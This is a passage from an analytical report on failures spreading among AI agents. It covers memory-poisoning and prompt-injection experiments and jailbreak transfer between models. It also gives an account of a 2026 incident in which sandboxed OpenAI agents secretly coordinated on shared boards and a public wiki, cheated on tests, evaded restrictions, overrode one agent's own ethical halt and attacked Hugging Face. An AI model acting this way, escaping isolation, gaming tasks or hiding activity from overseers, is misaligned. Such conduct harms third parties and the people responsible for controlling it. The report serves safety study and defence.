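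The spread also varied with the kind of work. Without the server, the infection reached a second hop in 50% of runs about healthcare operations but only 10% of runs about personal productivity. The researchers think that formal briefings, which are common in healthcare, carry the content more easily than casual notes. Each kind of work had only ten runs, but if the pattern holds, closing the routes that carry such briefings would limit the spread more than closing the same number of other routes.

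### One agent with many users

A company can also have a single agent that serves many people and remembers what all of them have told it. *MURMUR* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when one of those people is an attacker who can only send ordinary messages. An attack counted as successful if the agent later carried out the attacker's chosen action while helping someone else.

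With one attack and one other task, the attack success rate was 85% for Claude Sonnet 4, 69% for GPT-4.1 and 19% for GPT-4.1-nano. A filter on incoming messages lowered these rates to 56%, 43% and 7%. When the agent handled five tasks for different groups of users at once, most successful attacks affected at least four of the five.

Patlan and colleagues then partitioned the agent's context. A small model assigned each new user to a task group, and the agent could see only the messages and tool results of the group it was serving. Before the partition, attacks with GPT-4.1 as the agent's model succeeded in 82% of tasks in a simulated Slack workspace and 45% in an office environment. After it, no attacks succeeded in these two environments or in a third that simulated airline bookings.

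This is one of the few experiments that measure both the benefits and the drawbacks of a partition. With partitioning, the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 81% to 67% in the Slack environment and from 47% to 44% in the airline one, but rose from 72% to 75% in the office one. The losses came partly from sorting errors that hid messages the agent needed. Partitioning could also help with ordinary work, because the undivided agent began to confuse tasks and completed fewer of them when it had to handle five at a time.

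The zero success rate follows almost directly from the design, because the attacker's messages no longer entered the context the agent used for other groups. Users in the attacker's own group remain exposed, and an attacker with several accounts might be able to join several groups.

A shared memory can also connect platforms that look separate to users. Patlan and colleagues attacked ElizaOS, an agent framework that uses one memory across platforms. A message planted on Discord later made the agent send test cryptocurrency to the attacker when a user requested a transfer on X. Dividing users by platform would have protected them only if the operator had also divided the memory.

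Operators may be able to divide a memory without building a separate store for every user. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* describes experiments by Mudgal and colleagues in which an agent's memory search returned one user's private information to another. Partitioning the store, filtering entries by owner and checking the owner of each result could each block this. But if a user's own assistant has stored something harmful from a file, the entry will pass an ownership check, which only establishes whose entry it is.

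*When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) describes two simulated robots that shared a context: a single call to a language model read both robots' observations and chose both robots' actions. An instruction planted in one robot's observations affected the other in 60% of runs in one phase of the experiment and 100% in another. Giving each robot its own call stopped the spread, even though the robots still shared a planner and a memory, but it didn't protect a robot from instructions in its own observations. Each condition had only five runs, so the difference between 60% and 100% is two runs, and the result doesn't show that shared memory is generally safe.

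### Contamination without an attacker

Shared memory can also spread mistakes without an attacker. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example involving a hospital database. One user tells the agent that "last year" means the past 12 months, which is right for that user's question. The agent stores the exchange and later uses the same meaning when another user wants the calendar year.

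Yang and colleagues wrote 34 such conventions and tested each one on up to three later tasks that it could affect. The agent, which ran GPT-4o, had completed all of those tasks correctly with a clean memory. With the convention in its memory, 60% and 71% of runs went wrong on two hospital databases, and 57% in a Slack workspace. Because the researchers chose tasks related to the conventions, these rates don't estimate how often ordinary work fails. The experiment also tested only the step from the first user to the next, not whether the error would keep spreading.

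They then had a language model remove conventions specific to one user from each exchange before the agent stored it. This lowered the error rate in Slack from 57% to 6%. On the hospital databases it fell only from 71% to 33% and from 60% to 41%, because the agent had also stored program code, which still contained the conventions after the model had removed them from the text. A filter between groups could fail in the same way if it checks the text of a shared file but not its formulas or scripts.

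Many of these errors would be hard to notice. On one of the hospital databases, 98% of failures were confident wrong answers, while on the other, 41% of failures produced no answer. An operator who waits for visible failures before separating groups could miss nearly all the failures on the first database.

Giving every user a private memory would prevent this contamination but stop colleagues from benefiting from one another's work. A better compromise might be a shared memory for each group of users who follow the same conventions, such as a hospital department. Another option, suggested by Yang and colleagues, is to label each entry with the user and task it came from and check that it still applies before reusing it.

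### Checks between groups

An operator who must leave a route open can inspect what passes through it. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, tested this in a pipeline of four agents that planned, executed, refined and validated a task. Without checks, the share of contaminated outputs rose from 40% at the first stage to 75% at the last. Checking each handoff between agents blocked all contamination. However, the check compared outputs with reference versions made before the contamination began, which an operator would not have for new work. Wang therefore treats this result as an upper bound.

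A more realistic check sends the output to a copy of the model that has not seen the contaminated context. In separate tests on eight models, with 20 runs each, this reduced contamination by 20–79%, with a median of 36.5%. When models checked their own output within the contaminated context, the effect ranged from a 45% reduction in contamination to a 14% increase. A checker between two groups should therefore not share memory or context with the group it checks.

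In the fleet of 10,000 agents in groups of 250, each infected group started large outbreaks in an average of 1.6 others. Such a check would lower this number to about 1.0, right at the threshold, if it blocked 36.5% of the infections that would otherwise cross between groups. Blocking 79% would lower it to about 0.3 and contain the outbreak, but blocking 20% would leave it at about 1.3, above the threshold. The calculation assumes that the check works as well on leaks between groups as it did in Wang's tests.

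Operators can also check what an agent is about to store. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, a classifier that checked for planted instructions flagged all 104 infected memories in the main test and none of the 104 clean ones. But it also wrongly flagged all 24 memories that contained legitimate instructions, such as a user's request to confirm a price before ordering. When the researchers had it check instead whether an instruction seemed to come from someone other than the user, it flagged only four of those 24 and still caught all 104 infected memories.

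This check lowers adoption, so unlike a partition it also protects agents inside an infected group. Its main gap was false beliefs stored without any instruction. The original version missed four out of five of these. The classifier caught most of the reworded content the researchers tried, but they did not optimise any content to evade it. They also did not rerun the outbreaks with the classifier in place, so its effect on R is unknown.

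## Audits and incidents in running systems

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose in advance which routes connected the agents. Operators of running systems often lack a complete list of routes, because software defaults and shared services can connect agents that are supposed to be separate. An audit can find these routes before any agent uses them, and incidents show which ones agents use.

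### Which set-ups leave a path open

Companies test agents by running many tasks in parallel, and the results mean little if the runs influence each other. Wu and colleagues examined 14 ways of deploying such tests, drawn from 15 public code repositories. The tests covered agents that write code, browse the web, operate a computer or phone, or call business software. Wu and colleagues mostly read source code and documentation, then checked selected cases with five probes on their own machine. They give details of six set-ups:

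| Set-up | What separate runs share | Result |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | A default network | Data passed from one run to another |
| SWE-bench Pro, scoring stage | A working folder for each task | One attempt could overwrite another's files |
| WebArena with BrowserGym and AgentLab | A web application and its accounts | Possible path, not tested |
| Harbor | Nothing, as each project has its own network | An attempt to read another run's data failed |
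| Inspect, generated templates | Nothing, as the network is off | Blocked, according to the source code |
| τ-bench, retail tasks | Nothing, as each run loads fresh data | Two runs had independent data |

In the mini-SWE-agent case, the researchers sent three new markers from one container to the other, and all three arrived intact. Switching off the receiving container's network blocked the transfer but still let the container run commands. An operator whose tasks need no network could therefore close this path with one setting. No language model took part in the probe, and the researchers supplied the other container's address, so the result doesn't show that an agent would find the path by itself.

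Three of the six set-ups had a confirmed or possible path. Wu and colleagues picked the cases that bore most directly on their hypothesis, so this result doesn't show how common such paths are. Different teams run the same public test on different container systems and cloud services, so an operator can't tell from a test's name whether its runs are separate and has to audit the system that is actually running.

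An audit of this kind shows which entries of the next-generation matrix could be above zero, but not how large they are. The SWE-bench Pro path may not belong in the matrix, since one attempt could spoil another's score without influencing any agent. Two bad results there could come from a filing error and easily be mistaken for contagion.

### Isolated agents on one message board

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each was supposed to work alone in its own sandbox. But about 1,200 of them posted more than 70,000 messages and files to a shared message board in five days. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

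These counts come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the investigators work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third works at Redwood Research, a safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and had access to about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million board entries, mostly file fragments.

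The agents found one another through an internal service that supplied them with software packages. OpenAI ran this service partly so that agents would not need direct internet access. All the sandboxes used it, and agents could see traces of each other's activity there. Many agents came across the board while using the service, which partly explains how agents reached it, a question Wu and colleagues had to leave open.

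The agents were nominally separated as finely as possible, into tens of thousands of groups of one. The earlier calculations favouring small groups do not hold here, because every group could read the same carrier, so a single message could reach any number of them.

Most agents never took part. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, 6% of them took part, and the share was smaller if it launched more. But the counts don't show how many agents saw the board and ignored it, because the investigators found their main set of transcripts by searching for agents that had interacted with it. There was also no comparison group of agents with the same tasks and no board.

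The transcripts cover only a little over 90% of activity on the board, and agents exchanged some messages elsewhere. The investigators delegated much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident, and they caught several errors in its analysis. The totals are probably more reliable than the classifications of what agents were trying to do.

### How fast agents joined

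Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted there, and after six hours 76 had. Starting from one agent, the number doubled about every 31 minutes on average over the first three hours. At the average rate of the next three hours, doubling would have taken nearly six hours.

An epidemic slows in this way when it runs out of susceptible members. Thousands of agents had not joined, but perhaps only a few of them were stuck on their task and exploring the package service that evening. Participation rose again after OpenAI launched further batches on 10 and 11 July, so the curve partly reflects the launch schedule.

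The early growth does not give a reliable reproduction number, because the estimate depends on how long an agent typically took to recruit others, which nobody measured. With the formula R0 = e^(rT), where r is the growth rate and T is that interval, the first three hours give 1.4 if T was 15 minutes and 3.8 if it was an hour. The interval is also hard to define when hundreds of agents read one page, because a newcomer may have responded to the first message, the latest one or the board as a whole.

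The attack spread quickly among agents that were already on the board. Early on 11 July, one agent found a way to obtain data from Hugging Face's servers, and another confirmed that it worked. About 20% of the agents on the board were involved at that point, and the share soon rose above 90%. By late afternoon, most of the board's traffic was about the attack.

The figure of over 90% refers to the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, so at least 480 of the about 700 attackers came from this group. Some of them may have taken part only briefly. Most of the other attackers had spent less time on the board, and agents that arrived during the attack tended to join it very soon.

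Models should not use this 90% as the adoption probability for a single exposure. If each agent read ten messages about the attack, a 21% chance of joining after each one would be enough for 90% to join. The harm rates of 40–95% in RogueHandoff-20 look similar, but each agent there received one piece of unsafe work without seeking it out.

### What the agents passed on, and what they already shared

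Some failures clearly spread from one agent to another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that stopped by itself after reasoning that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first one continued. This sequence is about as close as an incident can come to showing that one agent's failure caused another's.

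Agents also shared the means of attack. One found working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet and posted them to the board, where agents in other runs could get them. Without such credentials, even an agent willing to attack might have failed.

The history of the board's mailboxes shows why transmission is hard to establish from counts alone. On 9 July an agent created a personal mailbox, which nobody used. About five hours later, a different agent had the same idea, apparently without having seen the first mailbox. The earliest clear case of copying that Wijk and colleagues found came some eight hours after that, when an agent inspected a newly created mailbox and made one like it. Eventually more than 19,000 messages used mailboxes. Someone with only the dates and names could have wrongly traced all the later mailboxes back to the first.

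The agents also had a lot in common before they met. Many had tasks that could not be solved as intended. In a technical report published in August 2026, OpenAI says that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that some model had solved.

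Many agents also shared a reason for joining the attack. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model classified 97 as wanting information about how the test scored their work, 25 as having an assignment from another agent or dividing up the work, and 21 as expressing a wish to help their peers. The categories overlap, and the investigators did not check the classifications in detail.

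About 95% of the attackers also ran on the same internal research model. OpenAI found that agents had occasionally improvised channels during training, even when they had no collaboration tool, and that training had reinforced this behaviour. The tendency to look for other agents was thus partly in the model's weights, which makes it a common cause that wiping an agent's memory would not remove.

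A sort of natural experiment supports this explanation. OpenAI rebuilt the package service on 5 and 6 July after an outage, which erased an earlier message board. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were exchanging messages again about 19 hours after the first runs in the investigators' data began. They set up two boards that day, and the agent that started the main one did not know about the other. Agents had also communicated this way in May, and on a second copy of the service in June. Erasing a carrier removes the messages stored on it, but these agents still had their reasons for writing them.

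The most plausible explanation combines both kinds of failure. Impossible tasks and a shared model led many agents to look for help, the package service let them find each other, and their messages turned separate attempts at cheating into one attack. We cannot tell from the data how many of the 700 would have done something harmful alone.

Agents running the internal model may have joined the attack more readily than those running GPT-5.6 Sol. The search for agents that had interacted with the board returned 1,074 transcripts from the internal model and 122 from Sol. If 5% of the 700 attackers ran Sol, about 29% of the Sol agents on the board joined the attack, compared with 62% of the internal model's agents. These figures are rough, and agents on the two models may have had different amounts of time or started on different days.

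### Why the incident is worse than a count of infected agents

The earlier calculations assumed that leaks occur at a fixed rate. In this incident, agents looked for leaks they could use, and those with impossible tasks searched hardest. OpenAI also found that participation in the board rose with the amount of reasoning an agent was allowed. A fault that strikes many agents at once can therefore increase contact between them at the same time. An operator who measures leaks while tasks are going well could badly underestimate the leak rate.

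Epidemic models also usually treat harm as proportional to the number infected, which leaves out what infected agents can achieve by working together. The agents on the board pooled discoveries, divided up work and took over from one another. Wijk and colleagues judge that they reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Keeping 700 agents apart could therefore have prevented much of the damage, even if every one had still tried to cheat.

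Coordination depended heavily on a few agents. One coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments on the board during its active periods, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. In the early hours of 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same time, including the main coordinators of the attack, and activity then fell sharply. We can't conclude that losing the coordinators caused the drop, because many ordinary participants stopped too and the attack had produced little that helped the agents. Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on 13 July.

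The board remained, and after 13 July a later set of agents found it and began signing their messages cryptographically, a practice earlier agents had introduced to prevent impersonation. So even a safeguard can spread through a carrier such as the board after most of the agents that devised it have gone.

Agents also used the board to restrain each other, though rarely. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first dropped it. Ethical doubts seldom changed what agents did. Across all the transcripts, the investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

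Giving each batch of agents its own copy of the package service might have kept the boards small. Suppose OpenAI had launched 20,000 agents in batches of 100, and 6% of them would use a board if they found one. Each board would then have had about six users, too few for projects that took dozens or hundreds of agents. There could have been up to 200 boards, so separating the batches would have made each outbreak smaller without reducing the number of seeds. It would also have worked only if no batch could reach another batch or a public website.

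### A public wiki as a shared board

OpenAI agents had already used a public website in this way. In *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, Seetharaman and Satter reported for Reuters in September 2026 that agents had made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German site for programmers, starting in May. Agents shared ways to cheat on tasks, get around OpenAI's restrictions and hide what they were doing.

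The wiki where the agents met had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that the agents posted 18,000 messages there in six weeks, under 3,700 names they had given themselves.

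The number of those names may not match the number of agents, since one agent can use several names and several agents can share one. There were about five messages per name on average, compared with nearly 60 messages and files per agent on the July board. The shorter visits would make sense if agents were trading answers on a timed test, as Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes.

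The researchers who discovered the activity linked it to OpenAI because about half of the names suggested an affiliation with the company, server logs pointed to cloud infrastructure that OpenAI sometimes uses, and OpenAI employees repeatedly visited the site afterwards. OpenAI at first told Reuters that it could not respond to a report it had not seen. It later acknowledged what it called the "wiki incident" and, Fortune (2026) reports, classed it as misalignment similar to cases it had already disclosed.

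OpenAI also said that the wiki activity was unrelated to the attack on Hugging Face. If so, agents adopted the same solution at least twice without one case leading to the other. A shared tendency among the models would explain this, but the public accounts do not rule out that some agents learned of the wiki from others.

The wiki's moderator tried to clean it up, and on 19 June agents noticed that pages were disappearing in alphabetical order, so they made backup copies with names at the end of the alphabet. Willison, a software developer who compiled a timeline on his weblog, notes that activity fell to zero on 22 June, apart from a last flurry on 1 and 2 July, presumably because OpenAI shut the agents down. Deleting contaminated pages is a poor defence if the agents that write them can keep writing more.

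OpenAI eventually began stopping the test on 19 July. Early on 20 July, it disabled 311 repositories in the package service that agents had used to communicate. If it had only stopped the test, the next agents to use the service could still have read the messages.

Reuters later reported that agents had used at least ten other sites, among them a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts teacher had set up in 2008 and the personal websites of two Polish technology workers. No operator would think to put such sites on a list of forbidden channels. Blocking every outside address except a short list of approved ones blocks them too, provided that agents cannot reach them through an approved service.

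### Early warnings and a late response

OpenAI had several chances to act before the attack. An internal team saw an agent using a message board in late May. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to agents using the package service as a board, and the on-call responders advised that the test did not need to stop. The leaders who handled the outage in early July did not know about the board or understand its significance.

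Agents set up the new boards on 8 July, and one board had 53 active users after three hours. OpenAI did not begin to investigate until an alert 11 days later, on 19 July, and it connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. The earlier warnings show that better detection alone might not have shortened this delay, because somebody also has to recognise contact between supposedly separate agents as a reason to stop them.

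### What OpenAI changed and what it measured

By late August 2026, OpenAI had announced changes that act on different parts of the problem:

| Measure | What it should reduce | Evidence that OpenAI reports |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger sandboxes, stricter network limits, and restricted or replaced common services | Leaks between runs | A description of the controls and of plans to test them |
| Monitoring of agents' reasoning, with alerts to staff | Time before someone stops infected agents | The current monitor would have raised an alert more than a day before the breach |
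| The system prompt and harness used in its products | Harmful actions by each agent | Attempts to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold |
| Training agents to stop at impossible tasks and distrust unauthorised instructions | Seeds and adoption | Work in progress |

The published tests therefore concern prompts and monitors. OpenAI describes how it separated agents but gives no before-and-after measurement. It has removed the package service from the research environment, requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines, and places two independent layers of network controls around those machines. These steps address the route that agents used in July, but an operator can't tell from them how much contact between runs remains.

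The hundredfold reduction comes from preliminary experiments in which OpenAI tested whether agents would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. It does not measure spread between agents. An agent on the July board also had hundreds of peers telling it that the attack was under way and needed help. The reported result does not show that the new prompt would cut adoption a hundredfold under that pressure as well. If it did, it would stop any outbreak with an R0 below 100.

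The monitoring result is also likely to be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitor with the incident in mind and then tested it on the same incident. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the work if they can't show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. These targets look fast enough, because at the July board's early growth rate, about four agents would have been using it after an hour.

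Wijk and colleagues did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its planned fixes, which were outside the agreed scope of their investigation. Their report therefore does not include an independent estimate of how well the new separation works.

OpenAI advises other organisations to combine several independent controls, assuming that any one of them may fail. It also recommends testing the controls continuously, because gaps can appear when several unrelated changes add up over days or weeks. This advice fits the audit by Wu and colleagues, in which one network setting decided whether two runs could exchange data.

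Operators could extend that audit to test separation by placing a harmless marker in one run and counting how many other runs can read it, before and after a change to the system. To find out whether agents would use a path between runs, they would also need runs that give agents a reason to look for one, such as a task with a missing file. The agents that began OpenAI's first message board in May were looking for a missing file.

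## Measurements of failures that agents share without any contact

Separating agents' messages and files gives no protection when a bad update, a misleading prompt or a weakness in the model makes agents in every group fail on their own. The next-generation matrix K does not describe these common-cause failures, because nothing passes from one agent to another. In the formula that Wu and colleagues use for the expected number of cases, these agents all belong in v, the list of seeds, so the whole fleet can fail even when K and R0 are both zero.

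### How a small shared cause defeats separation

If four sealed groups each fail with probability 1% in a given period, and their failures are independent, all four fail together with probability 0.01⁴, or once in 100 million periods. If instead a tenth of each group's failures come from a cause that makes all four fail, that cause occurs with probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. All four then fail together about once in 1,000 periods, 100,000 times as often.

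Adding more groups would not help. With this shared cause, ten groups would still all fail together in one of every 1,000 periods, while ten independent groups would practically never do so. An operator who watched each group separately would not notice the problem, since each would still fail 1% of the time.

Engineers split a component's failure rate λ into an independent part, λ_ind, and a part from events that take down the whole set, λ_ccf. They call the shared fraction, λ_ccf/λ, the beta factor (β). According to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), the beta-factor model is still the default for common-cause failure in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers safety-related control systems.

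*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) applied the beta factor to three models that read hazard statements from pages about chemicals. On substances with several statements, GPT-5-mini failed in none of 70 runs, Gemini-2.5-Flash in 7 of 69 and Qwen2.5-VL-3B in 30 of 70. A majority vote of the three failed in 1 of 70 runs, which was better than either of the weaker models but no better than GPT-5-mini alone.

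The researchers calculated the effect of different values of the beta factor but did not measure its actual value. Increasing it from 0 to 1 raised their upper estimate of the system's failure probability only from 6.1% to 7.1%. The change is small because they define shared-cause failures as a fraction of the best model's failures, and that model hardly ever failed. Making one group very reliable therefore limits how often all groups can fail together. The test covered only nine substances, so the percentages are rough.

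### Algorithmic monoculture

The theory behind these worries is about algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The name comes from farming, where a single pathogen can destroy a field of identical crops. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that a monoculture can do harm even without such a shock.

In their model, two firms hire one candidate each. Each firm can rank the candidates by its own judgement or with a more accurate algorithm. If both use the algorithm, they get the same ranking, so the firm that hires second has to take the algorithm's second choice. If they rank independently, the second firm's favourite is often still available. Under certain conditions, each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, yet both would hire better people on average if neither used it. The harm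 depends on the algorithm making mistakes, since a perfect shared ranking would give the best possible result.

This result applies most directly to groups of agents meant to find different solutions to the same problem. Its wider significance is disputed, including by one of its authors. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, warn against judging monoculture by a quick analogy with agriculture and doubt that it makes people more likely to be shut out everywhere. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the loss in one kind of hiring market and finds no grave risk there. Neither objection changes the calculation with four groups, which assumes only a shared cause of failure.

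In the Gradient Institute report *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to AI agents and call it "monoculture collapse". In their invented example, a company fine-tunes five fraud-detection agents from the same model. All five miss a new type of fraud, and the system reports high confidence because they agree. Reid and colleagues distinguish this from conformity bias, in which agents talk each other into an error. Cutting contact between agents could reduce conformity bias, but these five would still miss the fraud.

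Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* recommends treating unanimous agreement in a new or ambiguous situation as a possible warning sign, and using checks that work differently, such as human review or fixed rules.

### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers that hundreds of models gave to multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The rate would have been 33% if they had each picked a wrong answer at random. In a set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

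When two models both answered a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they came from the same company or had the same architecture. This was also more likely with more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

Kim and colleagues also simulated up to 20 firms that used randomly chosen models to screen job applicants. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of its applicants. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview from any firm, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen independently. Some of those applicants may have been poorly suited to the job, so the gap may not be entirely due to error.

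How often models are wrong at the same time is a separate measure from how often their wrong answers agree. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured simultaneous errors in nine models from seven families. Each model judged how two sentences were related in 1,000 cases and was wrong in 28–36% of them. All nine were wrong in 51 cases, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. In 29 of those cases they all gave the same wrong answer, and when the panel was unanimous, it was wrong about 9% of the time.

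Kohli converts the average correlation between two models' errors, φ, into a number of independent votes:

n_eff = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ].

With k = 9 models and φ = 0.391, the panel is worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation cannot raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The correct answer in each case was the majority view of 100 people, and the sample deliberately included cases on which people disagreed, so some "errors" may be defensible minority views.

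Even in a larger set, all the models failed some of the same tasks. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems, and all of them failed the same 17, or 5.2%. The correlations between pairs of models predicted that all 67 would fail only 2.3% of the problems.

Correlations between pairs of groups don't determine how often all the groups fail together. For example, suppose three groups each fail on half of tasks, and any two fail independently. All three fail together on a quarter of tasks if the number of groups that fail is always odd, but never if it is always even. An operator should therefore count the tasks on which every group fails, as well as comparing groups in pairs.

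Chen's estimate rests on only 17 such problems, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Some of the problems may have been too hard for any model, but for an operator that difficulty is still a common cause of failure, as the impossible tasks were in the July 2026 incident.

Models' errors overlap more on some tasks than on others. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1–0.3 among people. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026), an audit of translations from the ancient language Pali, found much less overlap. Of the 150 passages where it found a major error, 132 had major errors from only one of the four models, and none had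 major errors from all four. However, the audit examined fewer than half of the translations of these passages, so it may have missed some shared errors.

A shared prompt can also make failures occur together. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) studied repeated runs of a single model. Its errors on different questions rose and fell together when all the questions in a run used the same random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. When Ali drew each answer independently, the pattern disappeared. Agents that share a model and a prompt may therefore fail together even when they work on different tasks.

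### How often an attack on one model works on another

An attacker who sends the same harmful content to every group doesn't need it to spread between them. The number of groups that fail then depends on how often an attack that works on one model also works on the others. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that many attacks in an earlier public competition worked across models, and warns of correlated failures across AI systems.

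In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) took 2,679 attacks that had succeeded in a later competition and reran them on 15 models. The share that worked ranged from 2.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 53% for Qwen3 VL 235B. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44–81% of the time, depending on the model, but almost none of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Claude Opus 4.5.

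Using a different model from other groups protects a group fairly well against attacks developed on a weaker model, but gives it little protection against attacks that worked on a more robust one.

Multiplying the attack success rates for two models would underestimate how often the same attack beats both. In the competition, 0.5% of attempts beat Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, so independence would imply that 0.04% of attacks beat both. If 44% of the attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 also beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, then 0.22% beat both, about five times as many. This comparison is rough, because participants could adapt an attack from one model to another, which may have made attacks transfer more often.

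*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) compared 20 open-weight models and found that attacks transferred better between models with similar internal representations of text. Transfer was never low between very similar models, but strong attacks sometimes worked on dissimilar models too.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, tested how different two models need to be. They made 150 small models, gave them all the same safety training, and measured how often each failed to refuse 3,212 harmful prompts. They then compared pairs of models:

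| What the two models share | Correlation of failure rates across prompts | Failure rate of the second model on the first one's worst prompts, relative to the first |
|---|---|---|
| Original training run, but not the order of fine-tuning examples | 0.984 | 99% |
| Training data, but not the training run | 0.811 | 93% |
| Neither training data nor training run | 0.779 | 92% |

The "worst prompts" are the 10% of prompts on which the first model failed most often. Two fine-tuned copies of one model were almost interchangeable. Training a new model from scratch changed which attack worked best, but attacks that worked well on one model worked nearly as well on another.

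These models each had only a billion parameters and received the same safety training. Models from different companies may differ more, as the wide range in Dziemian and colleagues' results suggests.

### Giving each group a different model

Running each group on a different model guards against faults that only one model has, such as a bad update from one provider. It does not protect against a faulty prompt or data source that the groups share.

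In *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, He and Yu (2026) count the smallest number of separate faults that could mislead enough voting agents to approve a risky action. If three of five votes are enough and three voters read the same outdated data feed, that number is one, whatever models the voters run. Giving voters separate services does not help if those services all query the same database, because one fault there can mislead every voter who relies on it. Adding voters while still requiring three approvals cannot raise the number. To raise it, the operator has to give voters separate sources or change the voting rule.

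For faults in the models themselves, the benefit depends on how often each model fails and how strongly their errors correlate. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the formula

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)],

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. They had 15 open-weight models judge true and false claims, and read each model's judgement from its internal activity. The average correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families.

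If the first group's model fails 10% of the time, those correlations give these results for different choices of the second group's model:

| Model of the second group | Its error rate | Correlation | Both groups fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% |
| Different family | 10% | 0.26 | 3.3% |
| Different family, less accurate | 15% | 0.26 | 4.3% |
| Same family, more accurate | 5% | 0.36 | 2.9% |

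Choosing a model from a different family reduces shared failures if the new model is equally accurate, but a moderately less accurate model cancels the gain. Gorbett and colleagues' measurements fit this pattern. Two models from the same family both accepted a false claim 9.8% of the time, and two from different families did so 8.9% of the time. With another way of reading the models' judgements, the rate was slightly higher for different families (8.9%) than for the same family (8.4%).

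An operator can choose models more carefully by comparing how they produce text instead of going by model family. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) estimated these differences among 38 models by measuring how well a program could compress their answers together. Teams of five models selected for large differences gave about 10% fewer wrong answers by majority vote than other teams of similar ability. This gain is useful, but far smaller than it would be if the models failed independently.

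The drawbacks of using different models are easier to predict. If four groups each fail 1% of the time, an average of 0.04 groups fail per period. Moving two of them to a model that fails 3% of the time doubles that average to 0.08. This may still be worthwhile if losing all four groups at once would be much worse than losing one or two. Reid and colleagues add that maintaining different agents takes resources and sacrifices some of the predictability of a standard system. Grouping agents by model can also raise R0 if the agents replace the contacts they lose.

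Before paying for a second model, an operator could run it and the current model on the same sample of real tasks and known attacks and count how often both fail. To show with 95% confidence that both models fail together on fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks, the operator would need about 3,000 tasks without a joint failure. Even then, the test provides little evidence about causes of failure that the sample does not contain.

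### Telling transmission from a shared cause

When many agents fail, the operator has to decide whether to cut links or repair something the agents share. The order in which they fail gives a first clue. Suppose 200 agents receive a faulty update at the same moment, and each meets a task that triggers the fault once an hour on average. Compare that with a failure that starts in one agent and spreads with an R0 of 2 and an hour between infections:

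| Hour | New failures after the faulty update | New failures from spread |
|---|---|---|
| First | 126 | 2 |
| Second | 47 | 4 |
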